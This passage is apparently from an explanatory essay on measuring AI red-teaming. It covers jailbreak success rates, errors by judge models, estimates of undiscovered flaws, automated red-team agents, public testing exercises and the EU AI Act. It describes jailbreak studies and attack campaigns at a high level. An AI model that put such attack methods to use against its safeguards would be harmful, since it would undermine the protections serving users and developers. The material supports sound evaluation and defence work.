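Whether the assistant is safe enough also depends on facts about the business. With 1,000 fraudulent attempts a month, a 1% success rate and a £100 limit on refunds, the retailer would lose up to about £1,000 a month on average. The managers can compare that loss with what the assistant saves. But the number of attempts comes from the retailer's fraud records, not from the red team, and it may rise once one fraudster succeeds and tells others. A leak of customers' addresses has no obvious price, so somebody has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

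### What a success rate measures

Claims about rarity usually rest on an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed, given a stated range of goals, stated conditions and a stated definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if all three match, and in published research they often don't.

One paper they examined reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, while an older method managed 31%. The new method had 392 replies to choose from for each harmful request, and the older one had a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried no jailbreak at all. They sent plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that makes replies more random, and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17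 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model. (The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is approximate too.)

The requests themselves may be a poor measure of harm. That other study's "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

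The judge, usually another model, adds its own errors. If 2% of attacks on the retailer's assistant really succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, the reported rate will be:

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%

Most of the reported successes would then be mistakes. The judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues constructed, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each, yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. A person should therefore check a sample of the verdicts for each model, including attacks the judge marked as failures.

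### Estimating how many flaws remain

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed that security researchers borrow a method biologists use to count the frogs in a pond. The biologists catch some frogs, mark them and let them go. Later they catch some more and check what share are marked.

Instead of frogs, the retailer could have two red teams look for flaws separately. Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B finds 15, including five that Team A also found. Team A therefore found a third of Team B's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws there are, the total is 60:

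20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Between them, the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so an estimated 30 remain unfound.

Geer recommends a slightly corrected formula, which gives an estimate of 55 flaws in total, 25 of them unfound. Both figures are rough because they depend heavily on the overlap. The simple estimate would have been 75 with four flaws in common and 50 with six.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. *STAR* (2024), a paper on making red-teaming more systematic, warns that testers tend to look for familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. The table shows how this can affect the estimate.

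| | Flaws that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Hard to find | 120 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 130 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The teams have the same results as before, so the estimate is still 60 flaws. But there are really 130, and 100 of them remain unfound. Four of the five flaws that both teams found were easy to find, which makes Team A look more thorough than it was. It found a third of the flaws that Team B found, but only 15% of all flaws.

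Geer describes a remedy from software engineering, which is to sort the flaws by how hard they are to find and estimate the number in each group separately. In the example this gives the right answer, 10 easy flaws and 120 hard ones. But the figure of 120 rests on a single shared finding, and real teams can only guess how hard each flaw was to find.

The same weakness appears in real data. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on results from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

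The teams also have to work independently. If both start from the same published list of jailbreaks, they will find many of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. If one concentrates on photographs and the other on help articles, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the method always needs some assumption that the data can't test.

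With jailbreaks, the teams also need a rule for when two differently worded messages count as the same flaw. A loose rule increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while a strict one may leave no overlap, which makes a usable estimate impossible. The teams should agree on the rule before they see each other's findings. The method is probably best kept for flaws with clear boundaries, such as a tool that fails to check who owns an order.

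Geer's other method needs only one team. Suppose it finds 20 flaws in its first week, the retailer fixes them, and an equally thorough search in the second week finds 15. The drop of a quarter suggests that a week's search finds about a quarter of the flaws present, so there were about 80 at the start. If the second search also found 20, the retailer would have no evidence that the flaws were running out. Geer wanted to know the total because fixing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six but hardly worth the effort if there are 6,000. If testers keep finding new jailbreaks at a steady rate, the retailer should probably spend less on blocking them and more on limiting what a fooled assistant can do.

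A high estimate from either method is a useful warning, but a low one offers little reassurance, because neither method counts flaws that nobody was looking for.

### How instructions shape the findings

What testers look for depends partly on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found that the instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, and others left the definition to the tester.

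The researchers then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers, using instructions from five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set of instructions for three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the type, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest specified directions for making the poison ricin.

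The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the replies, and 20,812 of the replies were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harms | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
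| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The differences are larger on some models than on average. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the ricin version 5.3%. A developer who ran only the ricin version would conclude that the model was much safer.

Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to test for matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This is not very surprising, since models may be weaker against some harms than others. The effect of examples is more surprising, because the testers are in principle still looking for the same thing.

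But the evidence about examples is weaker. The researchers deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail, while the examples and definitions came with the original five exercises, so some other feature of those exercises could explain the differences. The same may be true of length. They got similar patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target, but they haven't tested human red-teamers, who may ignore instructions or interpret them creatively.

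Whatever the exact percentages, the retailer's managers should ask to see the team's instructions along with its findings. If the instructions mentioned only refunds, the absence of findings about customers' addresses is very little evidence that the addresses are safe.

### What automated red-teaming speeds up

Newer automated tools use an AI agent to run the whole test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, describes an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses attacks from more than 45 types, runs them and writes the report.

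They had it attack Meta's Llama Scout with 68 goals, such as producing ransomware. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 attempts, without anyone writing code. They say such work used to take weeks, but they didn't time people doing the same job. They expect a comprehensive test to take days. The saving is probably still large, because assembling and running thousands of attempts by hand is slow.

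Dheekonda and colleagues report a headline success rate of about 85%, which matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But they classify only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The model refused the other 253, so 152 of the findings must be refused attacks. The same AI model wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The tool lets a person overrule the judge, which would be a good use of some of the time the tool saves.

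Automated tools can also seem more thorough than they are. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures "coverage" as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the tool found anything, so a tool could get full marks with one success in each category.

*STADS* (2018) offers a better measure by applying the statistics of discovering new species to automated software testing. One of its estimates uses the number of flaws that have appeared exactly once. If 10,000 random test prompts produce 30 kinds of failure, 12 of which appeared only once, the chance that the next prompt will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. The team can expect to send more than 800 further prompts before finding one, which helps it decide when to stop. The estimate covers only flaws that the testing program could find, so a program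 that never sends photographs will not reveal flaws triggered by photographs, however long it runs.

One run of an AI tester may not be enough. Snyk (2026), a security company, had AI models review the same code for flaws five times with the same instructions. The models reported 161 problems that Snyk's own scanner did not. Of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Some may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes a model mistaking harmless code for a flaw because it looked like one. Repeating the review turns up more possible flaws, which gives a person more to check. Repeated runs also can't substitute for Team A and Team B, because the runs share the same blind spots.

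The software that connects a model to its tools could influence an agent's red-teaming performance as much as the model did, according to research by the security company Lasso that Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*. A report should therefore describe the whole testing set-up, not just name the attacking model.

Dheekonda and colleagues leave it to people to choose what to test, interpret the findings and decide what risk is acceptable. They acknowledge they haven't compared their agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. Their case study covered only the text a model produced, so it doesn't show whether their agent would notice that a courier's note can trigger a refund.

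### What the public adds

Another way to find different flaws is to recruit different testers. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that developers' own teams are often too alike and rely on the developer's idea of harm. They describe three public exercises from 2024:

- **A national exercise with NIST.** Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.
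- **A contest at a security conference.** The 30 best performers from the national exercise attacked office software that four companies had submitted. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for red-teaming.
- **A challenge in Asia and the Pacific.** Singapore's government helped to organise tests for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

The Singapore exercise is the best argument for public testing. Someone who grew up with a stereotype can recognise it in a reply that a team in California would pass as harmless. But even with a large crowd, the result doesn't measure how common the failures are. The national exercise asked people to produce as many bad replies as possible, which rewards repeating whatever works. Kennedy and colleagues describe the designs without giving success rates, so they don't show how much the public found that experts would have missed.

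### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) says that treating red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper bases this on six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and on 104 research papers.

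The six exercises had little in common. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers mentioned six or seven months of testing. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

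All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. By itself, this is weak evidence that developers ignore red teams' findings, since a developer may fix a problem or reasonably judge it minor. Incentives are a greater concern, because a developer's own team may hesitate to recommend cancelling a release, and an outside team usually has no power to stop one.

Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the researchers thought nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. This imbalance matters for the retailer, whose worst risks are theft and leaked addresses.

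Feffer and colleagues still support red-teaming. In every exercise, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they publish. They want developers to use red-teaming alongside audits and impact assessments, and to report what it cost, whether it met its goals, what they changed as a result and what other tests they ran. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues raised a similar concern about red-teaming as a performance.

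CISA, which likewise treats red-teaming as one part of ordinary software testing, answers three common reasons for treating AI as a special case:

- **AI can injure people.** So can other software. Faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, led to several deaths.
- **AI has to cope with unfamiliar situations.** So does the software that brakes a car when a pedestrian steps into the road.
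- **AI is unpredictable.** Some ordinary faults also appear only occasionally. The Therac-25's depended on the order in which operations happened to run.

CISA is right that none of these problems is new. Its argument is weakest on unpredictability, because nobody can yet trace a jailbreak to a faulty line of code. That is a reason to adapt the tests, but it doesn't justify a separate testing system. CISA also defines AI red-teaming as work by a third party, which would exclude much of what developers currently call red-teaming.

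Under this approach, the retailer would collect other evidence before the launch. Its engineers can test the refund tool directly, and its staff can check how the assistant treats honest customers. It could then open the assistant to a few hundred customers with a £10 refund limit and compare its losses with the forecast. The trial would test the red team's assumptions about fraudsters, which more red-teaming could not do.

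### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. This testing is part of a broader duty to evaluate the models by standardised, up-to-date methods. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under the Act's timetable, the duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine these developers from a year later.

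The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems must, where appropriate, protect them against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, but the Act doesn't specifically require a red team. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

A good red-team report can document the adversarial testing that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires, but the article also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no minimum number of attack attempts and no maximum success rate for them, so two developers could both comply after tests of very different difficulty. Compliance wouldn't prove that a system is secure, and neither does the attestation that banks receive under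 DORA.

The duty falls on the developer of the retailer's rented model, if the model is powerful enough, and not on the retailer. The developer's tests will focus on dangers such as help with making weapons, and are unlikely to cover a customer who wants a refund for an undamaged lamp.
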